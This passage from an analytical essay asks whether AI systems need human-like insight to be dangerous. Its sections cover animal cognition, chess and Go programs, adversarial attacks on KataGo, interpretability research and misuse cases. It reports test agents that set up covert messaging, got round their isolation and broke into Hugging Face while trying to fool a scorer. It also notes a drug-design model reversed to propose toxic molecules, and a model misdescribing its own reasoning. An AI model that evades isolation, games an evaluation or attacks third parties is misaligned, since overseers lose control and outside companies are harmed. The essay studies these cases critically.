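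Critics suspected that GPT-3's training text contained many similar problems. Damian Hodel and Jevin West, and later Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell, tried letter strings with a scrambled alphabet. If the alphabet begins *x y l k w b f z t n* and *xylk* becomes *xylw*, then *bfzt* should become *bfzn*, because the last letter changes to the next one in the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell found that people still did well on such problems, while the scores of GPT models fell sharply. If the models had learned the relation, a new alphabet should have made little difference.

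Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that a scrambled alphabet also tests whether a model can count positions in an unfamiliar list, which language models of the time did badly. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code to do the counting performed about as well as people. This resembles the mistake with the dogs, where an irrelevant difficulty hid an ability. But Lewis and Mitchell also found that the order of the possible answers affected how GPT models matched stories but not how people did, which is closer to the case of Clever Hans. Most plausibly, these models could reason about relations to some extent but also relied on superficial cues.

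The dispute concerns models that are now several generations old. The first ARC-AGI test consists of puzzles in which a person or program sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on it in July 2026. Developers had been working on such puzzles for years, so practice may explain part of the score. Even so, machines are probably no worse than chimpanzees at analogies, though robots remain worse than chimpanzees at most things that involve hands.

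### A stage that machines skipped

Moravec himself expected machines to match the intelligence of simpler animals before that of humans. In *Robot* (1999), he forecast robots with the intelligence of a lizard by 2010, a mouse by 2020, a monkey by 2030 and a person by 2040. Instead, engineers built machines that could prove theorems and write essays before they built one with the intelligence of a mouse. Even early language models could write grammatical sentences, which no animal can do, but they could not have found their way around a box.

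Engineers may therefore not have to cross the gap between animal and human intelligence, just as someone travelling to Paris from London does not have to cover the distance from Lyon. A small gap would not bring AGI closer for engineers who are not starting from an animal, and they may still reach AGI by another route even if human thought differs in kind from animal thought. The argument from animals supports only the conditional claim that if someone had built a machine with all of an animal's abilities, they would be close to AGI.

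Supporters of this view could reply that the history confirms it. If *H* − *A*, the extra work needed to get from an animal to a person, is small, it is not surprising that machines did much of that work first.

This reply is consistent, but it implies that success in mathematics doesn't show that AGI is near. If Brooks and Zador are right, machines have been completing the smaller part of the work, and most of the rest remains. Someone who accepts their view should be more impressed by a robot that can clear a table in an unfamiliar house than by the results on FrontierMath.

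How much work on animal abilities remains before AGI depends on how AGI is defined. A machine that matches people at nearly all *cognitive* tasks needs to understand pictures and keep track of objects, but it may not need to leap between branches or fold a T-shirt. An AI lawyer or programmer could do without most of a squirrel's abilities, but an AI plumber could not. People who agree about every test score can therefore still disagree about how close AGI is.

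Animal abilities may also be easier for engineers to reproduce than they were to evolve. Training on human writing made many human abilities easier for machines to acquire, and training on video, simulation and recordings of robots may yet do the same for animal abilities. The low scores in robot tests show that this had not happened by the autumn of 2026, but not how much work it will take.

### Running the inference backwards

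Some people also reverse the argument, citing the success of language models. In a few years, largely through scaling, these models went from writing clumsy paragraphs to doing research mathematics. They reason that if scaling can do that for a machine, more of what apes already had probably turned them into people, and Darwin was right that the difference is one of degree.

In 2008, Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli doubted that greater processing capacity alone could have produced relational reasoning, and many researchers thought a neural network would need a built-in symbol system to do it well. Language models have no such system, but they now solve analogies. This is good evidence that a general learning system can acquire relational reasoning without machinery designed for it, which makes it more plausible that human brains did too.

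The success of scaling in language models isn't evidence that human intelligence arose by scaling up animal intelligence. A quartz watch keeps better time than a pendulum clock, but taking the watch apart reveals nothing about how the pendulum works. Scaling would also support Darwin's claim only if small models resembled animals in the relevant way, and they don't. GPT-2 was already learning from human language, as its successors did, so scaling never turned a mind without language into one with it.

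Chimpanzees passed the relational matching test after training with tokens, which suggests another explanation for the models' success. If symbols made by people help an ape to compare relations, training on trillions of words may do the same for a neural network. The machine results would then support theories that emphasise culture and language at least as much as those that emphasise capacity.

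Besides adding computing power, developers trained later models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, and gave them tools and ways to keep notes. Even the earliest of these models may have had something that animal brains lack. Modern language models use a mechanism called attention, which lets the network use information from any earlier word in the text. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic found that even a very small network, with two layers of attention, can learn to continue a repeated pattern. If A was followed by B earlier in the text, the network predicts B the next time A appears, even if A and B never appeared together in its training data.

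A network with only one layer does not learn this general trick, because one layer has to record which word came before each position and a second has to search those records. The second layer could be called more of the same, because it is another copy of a part the network already had, or something new, because it makes possible an operation that one layer could not perform. The dispute over degree and kind can therefore arise even when engineers can inspect every connection in a machine, and scaling up a design does not show which of its parts were essential.

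The objection that machines took a different route can be overstated. Martin Schrimpf and colleagues reported in 2021 that the internal activity of language models predicts activity in the language areas of human brains, and that models that are better at predicting the next word tend to predict brain activity better. Untrained models already showed some of this similarity, so it may come partly from their design. But even a close match between language models and human brains would not show how human brains differ from those of chimpanzees, which the reversed inference is supposed to explain.

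A better test would leave out human writing. Researchers could train networks of the same design but different sizes on animal-like experience, in a simulated world with food, obstacles and other creatures, and then test them on relational match-to-sample. If only the larger networks passed, this would be direct evidence that greater capacity alone can enable an animal-like learner to reason about relations. If none passed until the researchers added language or a new mechanism, the theory that people differ from animals only in capacity would look much weaker.

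## Superhuman performance without human-like insight

A program can solve an analogy or prove a theorem without grasping why its answer is right. The second premise of the argument from narrow machines is that the programs that beat people succeed in this way, without human-like insight. Testing that premise requires a definition of insight that does not depend on having a human brain, which psychologists have needed since they began giving problems to apes.

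### Köhler's chimpanzees

In the 1910s the psychologist Wolfgang Köhler studied chimpanzees at a research station on Tenerife. In one test he fastened a banana out of reach and left a wooden box a few steps away. The apes jumped for the fruit and failed. Then one of them, Sultan, stopped pacing, moved the box towards the banana, climbed up and tore the fruit down. The test took about five minutes. Köhler thought Sultan had seen how the parts of the situation fitted together. *The irreconcilability of insight* (Shupe, 2024) quotes his criterion for insight: "a complete solution with reference to the whole lay-out of the field".

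Later researchers doubted that Sultan needed insight. His success may have depended on what he had already learned about boxes, which nobody had recorded. In 1945 Herbert Birch found that most of a group of captive chimpanzees could not rake in food with a stick, but that all of them could after they had sticks to play with for three days.

In 1984 Robert Epstein and colleagues got a very similar performance from pigeons. They taught the birds to push a box towards a target and, separately, to climb on a box and peck a toy banana. A pigeon that then found the banana out of reach looked back and forth for a while, pushed the box underneath, climbed up and pecked. *Current Understanding of the “Insight” Phenomenon Across Disciplines* describes this as "chaining" things the birds had already learned. *Animal Cognition* (2013) suggests that birds that pull up food on a string, another favourite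 example, may just keep pulling because they see the food getting closer.

Köhler noticed that his apes were bad at stacking boxes. Some held a box high against a wall, where nothing would support it. They seemed to understand that a box could help them reach fruit, but not what keeps a box up.

### What counts as insight

Psychologists recognise insight partly by its suddenness. The solver is stuck, then sees the whole solution at once. According to *Insights into conscious cognitive information processing*, this is how children aged seven or more usually work out how to bend a wire into a hook.

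They also look for restructuring, a change in how the solver represents the problem. Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of thumbtacks, and asked them to fix the lit candle to a wall. *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* explains that to solve this, people have to stop thinking of the box as a container for tacks and see that it could be a shelf. Another sign is transfer. Someone who understands why a solution works can use it on a new problem that looks different, and can tell when it will no longer work.

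Many psychologists also ask people whether they had an "aha" feeling, and some define insight by it. Animals can't answer, so researchers usually call an animal's solution insightful if they can't explain it by learned associations. Shupe argues that research on human insight and research on animal insight are therefore studies of different things, and prefers to describe the animals as reasoning about means and ends.

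Language models raise the opposite problem, because they can generate reports of an "aha" feeling whether or not they have one. In 2025 DeepSeek published a passage in which one of its models interrupted a calculation with a remark about an "aha moment". The model had learned from human writing, which often includes such remarks.

Suddenness does not help much in identifying insight either, since Epstein's pigeons also reached their solution suddenly. The difficulty of the problem does not help because a solver can always reach the same solution without insight. That leaves restructuring and transfer. A solver has insight into a problem if it represents the problem in a way that captures why the solution works, and uses that representation to find the solution. Transfer is the main outward evidence of insight. If the solver has grasped the reason for an answer, its answer should change when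 the reason no longer applies, and should stay the same when only irrelevant details change.

People often confuse three claims about a machine: that it gets the right answer, that it does so by a human-like process, and that it understands why the answer is right. A child who divides by a fraction by turning it upside down and multiplying gets the right answer by a human process, usually without knowing why the method works. An alien mathematician might understand why it works but think about it in a way no person could follow. A machine has human-like insight only if it both understands why its answer is right and reaches it by a human-like process.

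### Deep Blue

IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov by 3½ points to 2½ in May 1997. It searched possible continuations, scored the positions it reached, and assumed that each player would choose their best move. The score came from a formula that weighted about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. With help from grandmasters, Deep Blue's designers had chosen these features and set many of the weights by hand.

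A chess player has about 35 legal moves in a typical position. Looking twelve moves ahead, six for each side, means examining 35¹², or about 3.4 × 10¹⁸, positions. Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, so this would have taken it more than 500 years. It avoided most of this work through alpha–beta pruning. If the opponent has one reply that wins a queen, the program can reject the move without examining the other replies. In the best case, this leaves about 2 × 35⁶, or 3.7 billion, positions, which Deep Blue could examine in under 20 seconds.

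Deep Blue won at chess by a process unlike a human's. It examined far more positions than a grandmaster, who considers perhaps a hundred before moving. Any understanding of chess it had was in the scoring formula, where people had put it.

People can easily see insight in a machine's moves where there is none. Near the end of the first game, Deep Blue made a rook move that nobody could explain. According to Nate Silver's *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Kasparov and his team concluded that the machine had calculated extraordinarily far ahead. Murray Campbell, one of its designers, told Silver that a bug had kept the program from choosing a move, so it had picked a legal one at random.

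### AlphaGo and move 37

Nobody has found a good scoring formula for Go, so DeepMind trained neural networks to judge positions instead. One network learned to predict which moves strong human players would make, and then improved by playing against itself. Another learned to estimate who would win from a given position. AlphaGo combined these with a search that repeatedly explored the move with the highest value of

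*Q* + *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*).

Here *Q* is the average result the search has found for the move so far, *P* is the probability the network first gave it, *n* is the number of times the search has tried it, and *N* is the total number of tries for all moves from that position. The constant *c* determines how much the program explores. Suppose *c* is 1 and *N* is 100. A move with *Q* = 0.55 and *P* = 0.4 that the search has tried 60 times scores 0.62. A less promising move with *Q* = 0.50 and *P* = 0.1 that it has tried four times scores 0.70, so the search explores the second move next.

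AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players of his generation, by four games to one in March 2016. On move 37 of the second game, it put a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where experts hardly ever play so early. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake. AlphaGo's network put the chance that a person would play it at about one in 10,000, but its search found that the move led to good positions, and AlphaGo won the game.

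AlphaGo's process was more human-like than Deep Blue's, since Go players also use a trained sense of which moves are worth considering and then read ahead to check them. It is harder to say whether AlphaGo understood why move 37 was good. The formula explains how a move with a tiny *P* can be chosen because its *Q* is high, but *Q* came partly from a network that had learned its own way to judge positions, and that network may have captured something real about why some positions are strong.

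Lisa Schut and colleagues found some support for this in AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess. In 2025 they reported extracting concepts from the program and showing examples to four grandmasters, who then did better on new positions of the same type. AlphaZero had evidently learned concepts general enough for people to apply to new positions.

In the fourth game, Lee played an unlikely move at move 78. AlphaGo replied badly and lost. Demis Hassabis said afterwards that AlphaGo made its mistake on move 79, but that its estimate of its chances did not drop until about move 87. Strong human players also overlook things, so one lapse does not show a lack of understanding.

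### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In a blind test in 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted most of the shapes with about the accuracy of experiments, and two of its developers later shared a Nobel Prize.

AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure without simulating how it folds. It first searches for related proteins in other organisms. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so places in the chain that change together are probably close together. A neural network trained on the roughly 170,000 structures that scientists had already worked out combines these clues. It compares places three at a time, since if A is close to B and B is close to C, A can't be far from C. It then predicts a position for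 every atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's shape correctly. Nobody could work out a large protein's shape by thinking about it, so there is hardly a human process to compare with AlphaFold's. Some evidence about understanding comes from AlphaFold 3, a later version that also predicts where small molecules attach to proteins. Matthew Masters, Amr Mahmoud and Markus Lill (2025) altered the amino acids that hold a molecule in place, so that it no longer had a physical reason to stay there. AlphaFold 3 still tended to put the molecule in the same place, whereas a chemist who understood why it attached would have expected it to come loose.

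### How a weak opponent beat KataGo

Researchers have tested understanding most thoroughly in Go. KataGo is a free program that works much like AlphaGo but learned entirely by playing against itself, and it is far stronger than any person. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an attacker by having it play a fixed copy of KataGo and rewarding it for winning. During its search, the attacker could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

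The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against a version of KataGo that played without search, by luring it into passing too early and losing on a scoring technicality. The researchers then stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the same attacker lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second attacker got KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. In Go, a player captures any connected group, including a ring, by occupying every empty point next to it. Yet KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring.

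This attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which the researchers estimated made it much stronger than the best human players. With ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. The attacker lost to amateurs. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the trick by studying the attacker's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start.

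KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The original attacker almost stopped winning. After more training it found a variation that won 47% of games at 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested this defence and two others against new attackers:

| Defence | New attack | Positions examined per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
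|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 version) | Tricks KataGo into giving away two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 version) | A bigger, longer ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training attacker and defender in turn | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same nine rounds | A long ring, with many stones left open to capture | 512 | 81% |
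| A different type of neural network | A ring around small groups on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The different network was a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual network combines information from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suggested that this made large rings hard to judge. The new program beat professionals in two games out of three but still lost to attacks involving rings, which is evidence against that explanation. Tseng and colleagues think the more likely cause is training by self-play, in which a program only meets opponents that share its blind spots.

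The defences did help. The attacker that won 81% of games at 512 positions per move won only 4% at 4,096, and a defender could learn, with little compute, to beat any attacker that didn't change. The programs date from 2024 or earlier, so later ones may do better.

A person who has seen the trick once can recognise it in a ring of any size, because the same rule about empty points always applies. KataGo learned to defend the rings it had practised but then lost slightly different ones. If understanding is judged by whether learning transfers to new cases, KataGo did not understand what makes a ring vulnerable.

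KataGo could beat professionals but miss a threat that a beginner would notice, so its results against strong players did not predict how it would do against a weak player with an odd strategy. We expect anyone who can beat a professional to notice such a threat because the two skills go together in people.

The comparison with people is a little unfair. Nobody can play millions of games against a frozen copy of a human champion, and if someone could, they would probably find strange weaknesses in people too. We still see optical illusions after someone has explained them. KataGo's losses show that it has a gap in its understanding of one kind of position, not that it understands nothing about Go.

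### Looking inside language models

The three narrow systems and KataGo are good evidence for the second premise, but newer systems may be more human-like inside. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) provides the most detailed evidence for this objection. Gurnee and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models they studied.

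Most of what a human brain does is unconscious, but according to global workspace theory, a small amount of information becomes available to many of its processes at once. We can talk about this information, hold it in mind and reason with it. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something that plays the same role in a language model.

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each word, every layer updates a long list of numbers, *h*, and the model chooses the next word from the final list. The researchers calculated how a small change in the list at layer ℓ affects the final list at that word and later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts:

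*J*_ℓ = average of ∂*h*_final / ∂*h*_ℓ

Multiplying the list at layer ℓ by *J*_ℓ and converting the result into words, as the model normally does at the end, gives a ranking of words the model is disposed to say now or later. Many of these words never appear in its answer.

For example, the researchers asked a model how many legs the animal that spins webs has. The word "spider" appeared in the middle layers, and the model answered 8. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer became 6. They tried this on 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, and got the answer they expected 54% of the time in the smallest of three models and 70% in the other two. These replacements took effect in earlier layers than replacing the answer directly did, so they were probably not just inserting the new answer.

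The model also planned ahead. After a line of verse ending in "night", the word "fight" appeared in the model's internal state before it had begun the next line, which it ended with "the coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light", the line ended with "the morning light", so the planned rhyme had also changed the word before it.

Some abilities did not depend on these patterns. When given a passage in Spanish and asked for an author who wrote in that language, the model named Gabriel García Márquez. After the researchers replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French", it named Victor Hugo but still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. When they suppressed the most active patterns over a wide range of layers, accuracy on questions with a hidden step fell almost to zero, but the model could still judge whether a review was positive and answer multiple-choice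 questions. People can similarly speak grammatically without thinking about grammar, but need to concentrate to solve a puzzle.

These results weaken the second premise. A model that infers "spider" from webs, and eight legs from "spider", is using the right reason. Its answer also changes when that reason changes, whereas AlphaFold 3's answers often stayed the same when the reasons for them changed. This is a modest kind of understanding, reached through a process somewhat like ours.

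The resemblance is limited, though. Global workspace theory holds that signals in the brain loop and sustain a thought, whereas a language model's layers run once in a fixed order for each word. A model's earlier states also remain available to it. The method finds only concepts that have a single-word name, and it lists them without showing how they are related. For example, a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show that the spider has eight legs. Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli consider relations distinctive of human thought. In a broader test, only 76 of 192 replacements produced the expected answer at normal strength. The questions were also easy, and nobody has traced a research-level proof in this way.

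Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces outside experts the company invited to respond. Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop global workspace theory. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they mention several rounds of discussion with one of the researchers, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. Such scrutiny is useful, but it is not an independent replication. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether the models have experiences.

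Earlier work at Anthropic also found a process that was not human-like. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the rough size of the total while another computed its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, the method children learn at school. It had not used that method, so a model's own account of its reasoning is poor evidence of how it reasons.

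### When the strongest systems are no longer narrow

The argument from narrow machines made most sense when the machines that beat people could do only one thing. In *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*, Yampolskiy (2021) argues that to be dangerous, an AI need only be "superior to humans in a few strategic domains". He adds that a single system combining the many abilities machines had by 2020, such as translating and playing games, would on average outperform any individual person across all possible problems. Developers have since achieved broad ability mostly by training single models on a great variety of material, rather than by combining separate systems. The same model can now solve research-level mathematics problems, write software and, much less reliably, control a robot arm.

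The first premise is still true, but it matters less because general-purpose models now show more directly that machines can surpass people well before AGI. The second premise is true of Deep Blue and AlphaFold, and largely true of KataGo. For language models, it is partly false in simple cases and unproven in difficult ones. The argument is weakest when it relies on the claim that these models only match patterns.

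The argument does not need that part, because its third premise ties danger to what a system can do. Insight still matters indirectly, because it lets a system carry its abilities over to new problems. Without it, a program may fail badly when conditions change, as KataGo did.

The test of transfer also works on mathematics, where it does not require looking inside the model. A model that writes a correct proof has produced the reasons the theorem is true, but it may have assembled them from similar proofs. To check, researchers could remove a condition that the theorem needs and ask the model to prove the altered statement. A mathematician who understood the original proof would point to the step that no longer works. A model that wrote a confident proof would be making the same kind of mistake that KataGo made with rings of stones.

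## Whether a system unlike a human mind can be dangerous

According to the argument from narrow machines, whether a system is dangerous depends on what it can do, not on how it thinks. But a chess program can beat every living person at chess without hurting anyone, so proponents have to specify which abilities are dangerous and in what circumstances.

To be dangerous, a system needs a skill that can cause harm, such as finding weaknesses in computer networks. It also needs a way to affect the world, which can be an internet connection, a robot arm, or people who act on its output. Finally, something has to direct the skill towards harm, such as a malicious user or an aim of the system's own that leads to harm.

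A system has an aim, in this sense, if it chooses actions according to how well they bring about some result. It need not feel anything or wish anyone ill. For example, if developers train a program to drive a lorry across a city as fast as possible and forget to subtract points for hitting pedestrians, the program has a harmful aim without any malice.

Accidents are an exception, because they can happen without a harmful user or a harmful aim. A program that sets drug doses can kill a patient by mistake. Such accidents are more likely to surprise people when the program lacks human-like insight, because a doctor who relied on a program with gaps like KataGo's would not know when to overrule it.

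Most of these conditions clearly don't require human-like thought. Deep Blue and AlphaFold had superhuman skill without it. A system's access depends on what people connect it to, or on its skill at getting past barriers. A harmful user can supply whatever human thinking a plan needs. It is less clear whether a system could have a harmful aim of its own without human-like thought, since the harmful aims we know best, such as greed and revenge, are human.

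### A drug-discovery program in reverse

Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company, looks for new drugs with a program called MegaSyn, which proposes molecules and normally gives them lower scores if it predicts they are toxic. In 2020 a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited the company to speak about how someone might misuse such software. Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* describes how the company's chief executive, Sean Ekins, and a colleague, Fabio Urbina, prepared for the talk by having MegaSyn look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, on a 2015 Mac, it proposed 40,000, including the nerve agent VX and many new molecules that it predicted would be more toxic than VX. The researchers published a warning about the result in 2022.

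Urbina said the work was no different from what the company did every day. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of drug-design methods, explains that such programs are "indifferent to the sign of the objective they optimise", so redirecting them takes little more than a change of sign. MegaSyn is a good example for the argument from narrow machines because it had no concept of a weapon or a victim, but it had a potentially harmful skill, and a person could supply the harmful purpose.

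But nobody made or tested any of the molecules, so the experiment did not show that the program could harm anyone. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biological weapons, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly found that what works in theory may fail in practice. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the threat an "unreasonable spectre" and said the world already had enough chemical weapons. This is a strong objection, because someone who wants to poison people gains little from a longer list of poisons if the hard part is making one. *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk* points out that the law also restricts who may make or possess certain compounds and their ingredients. Elana Fertig, a cancer researcher, thought the speed of the search could still help someone develop a weapon faster. That is possible, but the experiment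 tested only how easily people can misdirect the software.

### A simulated attack on a company network

A program that attacks computers can carry out its designs without a chemist's help. In April 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports a test of a language model made by Anthropic. The test was a 32-step takeover of a simulated company network, which AISI thought would take a person about 20 hours. According to AISI, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

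A success rate of three in ten can be enough for an attacker, who may need to succeed only once. If each attempt has a 30% chance of success and the attempts are independent, at least one of ten will succeed about 97% of the time (1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97). A real attacker might not get ten attempts, because failures can alert the network's defenders. AISI's network had no active defenders, and the model faced no penalty for triggering alarms. AISI therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them, and said it could not tell whether well-defended ones were at risk.

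A month later, a newer version of the model completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reports in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. With so few attempts, luck could explain the difference. But the newer version also succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation, which no model had completed before. A small improvement in reliability at each step may also be enough to raise the success rate a lot. If all 32 steps were equally difficult, a model would need about a 96.3% chance of completing each step to finish the attack 30% of the time, and about a 98.4% chance to finish it 60% of the time.

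Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* reports the sceptical reply that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cybersecurity tests, yet no catastrophe followed its release. This suggests that skill on tests does not quickly lead to disaster, but it doesn't show why. The reason could be good defences, safeguards on the model, a shortage of skilled criminals who wanted to use it, or tests that were easier than real attacks.

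AISI gave the model its goal and its access to the network, so the test is evidence about the model's skill, not about what it would do on its own. Whether the model understood what it was doing made no difference to the result. A company that loses control of its network has the same problem whether the attacker understood each step or followed learned patterns.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

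In July 2026, AI agents attacked a real company without anyone telling them to. OpenAI was running a test called ExploitGym. Each agent, a copy of a language model able to run commands, had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag, to prove that it had succeeded. OpenAI had reduced the usual safeguards to measure what its models could do, but it intended the agents to have no internet access or contact with one another.

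Some of the tasks were impossible. One agent, stuck on one of these, discovered it could leave messages in the folder names of a shared software store, and other agents soon found them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents sent over 70,000 messages and files this way. METR, a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, investigated with help from Redwood Research. METR took no payment from OpenAI, though OpenAI could remove confidential details from the report.

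Within hours, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flags without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and believed that an automatic scorer would check how they had obtained each flag, so they began to look for ways to fool it. On 11 July hundreds of them turned to Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models and data, to look for information about the scorer. About 700 agents took part in an attack on the company and gained control of some of its servers.

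METR used AI agents to classify the reasoning of 100 of the attackers, who could each have several reasons for joining:

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Seeing what they could find | 44 |
| Instructions from another agent | 25 |
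| Resetting the software they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60 of the agents acted mainly to learn about the scorer, and about 30 mainly to find solutions or records. The investigators did not have time to check these classifications in detail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes the search for solutions more. In both accounts, the agents' ultimate goal was a better test result.

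A security team listing everyone who might gain from robbing Hugging Face would have thought of thieves, spies and business rivals, but probably not of software trying to find out how someone else was marking its exam. The closest human equivalent is a student who breaks into a school office to read the marking scheme. So a system's own aim can be harmful even if it doesn't include a wish to harm anyone.

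The check the agents were guarding against did not exist. OpenAI's version of the test looked only at the flag, so the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had already calculated. The attack did nothing for their scores. Their main reason to attack came from a misunderstanding, so a machine is not necessarily safer because it doesn't really understand what it is doing.

The case gives less support to the rest of the argument from narrow machines, because these agents were general-purpose language models whose written reasoning often resembled a person's. They divided up work, apologised for false alarms and sometimes gave up their own chance of passing to help the others. One wrote that the user had authorised an attack only on the target server, "not HF infra". This human-like reasoning was not much of a safeguard either. METR found that doubts like this rarely stopped the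 agents, and more than 90% of the 533 agents using the message board at the time joined in.

The security firm Bitdefender blames OpenAI, not the AI, because the company failed to isolate its test properly. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) takes the term in its title from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that complicated, tightly connected systems will have accidents even if nobody is especially careless. Both explanations are compatible with the agents being dangerous. A zoo, for example, is responsible for an escaped tiger because tigers are dangerous.

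### Novices in a laboratory

The evidence is more reassuring for hands-on work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that could be misused. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted five tasks similar to those involved in making a virus from its genetic sequence. They had 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading language models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

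Four people with language models completed the three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five people without them (6.6%). Chance could well explain this difference, but with only nine successes in all, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have made success about a quarter as likely or more than twice as likely.

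Hong and colleagues later combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The range for that estimate, 0.74 to 2.62, includes 1, so the models could have had no effect. The group with language models did better on 21 of 22 intermediate steps, which suggests that the models helped people get further without helping many of them finish.

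Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what a written answer leaves out. The models also made mistakes, especially in a task that involved analysing genetic sequences. So a model that scores well on written biology questions may still be unable to get a beginner through an experiment. This fits Moravec's observation that physical skills are hard for machines, since the beginner still had to do the physical work.

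The trial does not show that language models are safe in biology. It tested models from mid-2025, and it did not include experts, who already have the manual skills and could make better use of technical advice. It also provides no evidence about computer attacks, since a language model can carry those out without a person doing any manual work.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the term "intelligence" confuses capability, which is what a system can do, with power, which is how far it can change its surroundings. As dkalish explains in *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, they reject the common assumption among people who fear superintelligence that more capability will lead to more power, and they think safety depends mainly on institutions, incentives and regulation.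 They expect people and organisations to remain in control and, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI.

The long delay between modern-sized brains and modern technology partly supports the view that intelligence alone does not make a system dangerous. So does MegaSyn, an AI system that designed toxic molecules, because its designs could not hurt anyone unless people with a laboratory chose to make the molecules.

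The break-in at Hugging Face is harder for them to explain. OpenAI had not given the agents internet access, but the agents used their hacking skills to get it. Capability is difficult to separate from power when the capability is skill at getting around controls.

Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI failed as an organisation. In late May, one of its teams noticed some forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board, but the people who led the response to a security incident in July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They rebuilt the shared software store, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board within days. After attacking Hugging Face, the agents gained full control of one of OpenAI's research systems, and the company connected their activity to the break-in only on 20 July. Better isolation and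 communication might well have prevented all this.

The reply is fair, and it also makes capability more important than Narayanan and Kapoor's slogan suggests. How strong an organisation's controls must be depends on the system it is trying to control. A chess program does not need to be isolated from the internet, and OpenAI's controls were adequate for weaker models. If capability grows faster than institutions improve, an organisation may run a system safely one year and find its successor dangerous the next.

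### Harm and threats to humanity as a whole

An attack on one company is much less serious than a threat to humanity as a whole, meaning one that could kill everyone or permanently take away people's control over their future. Some people argue that only general systems could pose such a threat, and that narrow ones are easy to contain.

The argument about containment holds when the worry is a narrow system's own aims. A Go program has no representation of its power cable, its owners or the internet, so it can't plan to stop anyone from switching it off. But the argument does not apply to people who use such a system to do harm. Software is easy to copy, and MegaSyn ran on an ordinary computer that was several years old. To contain a narrow program, someone would have to control everyone who had a copy, and those people can plan, hide and lie.

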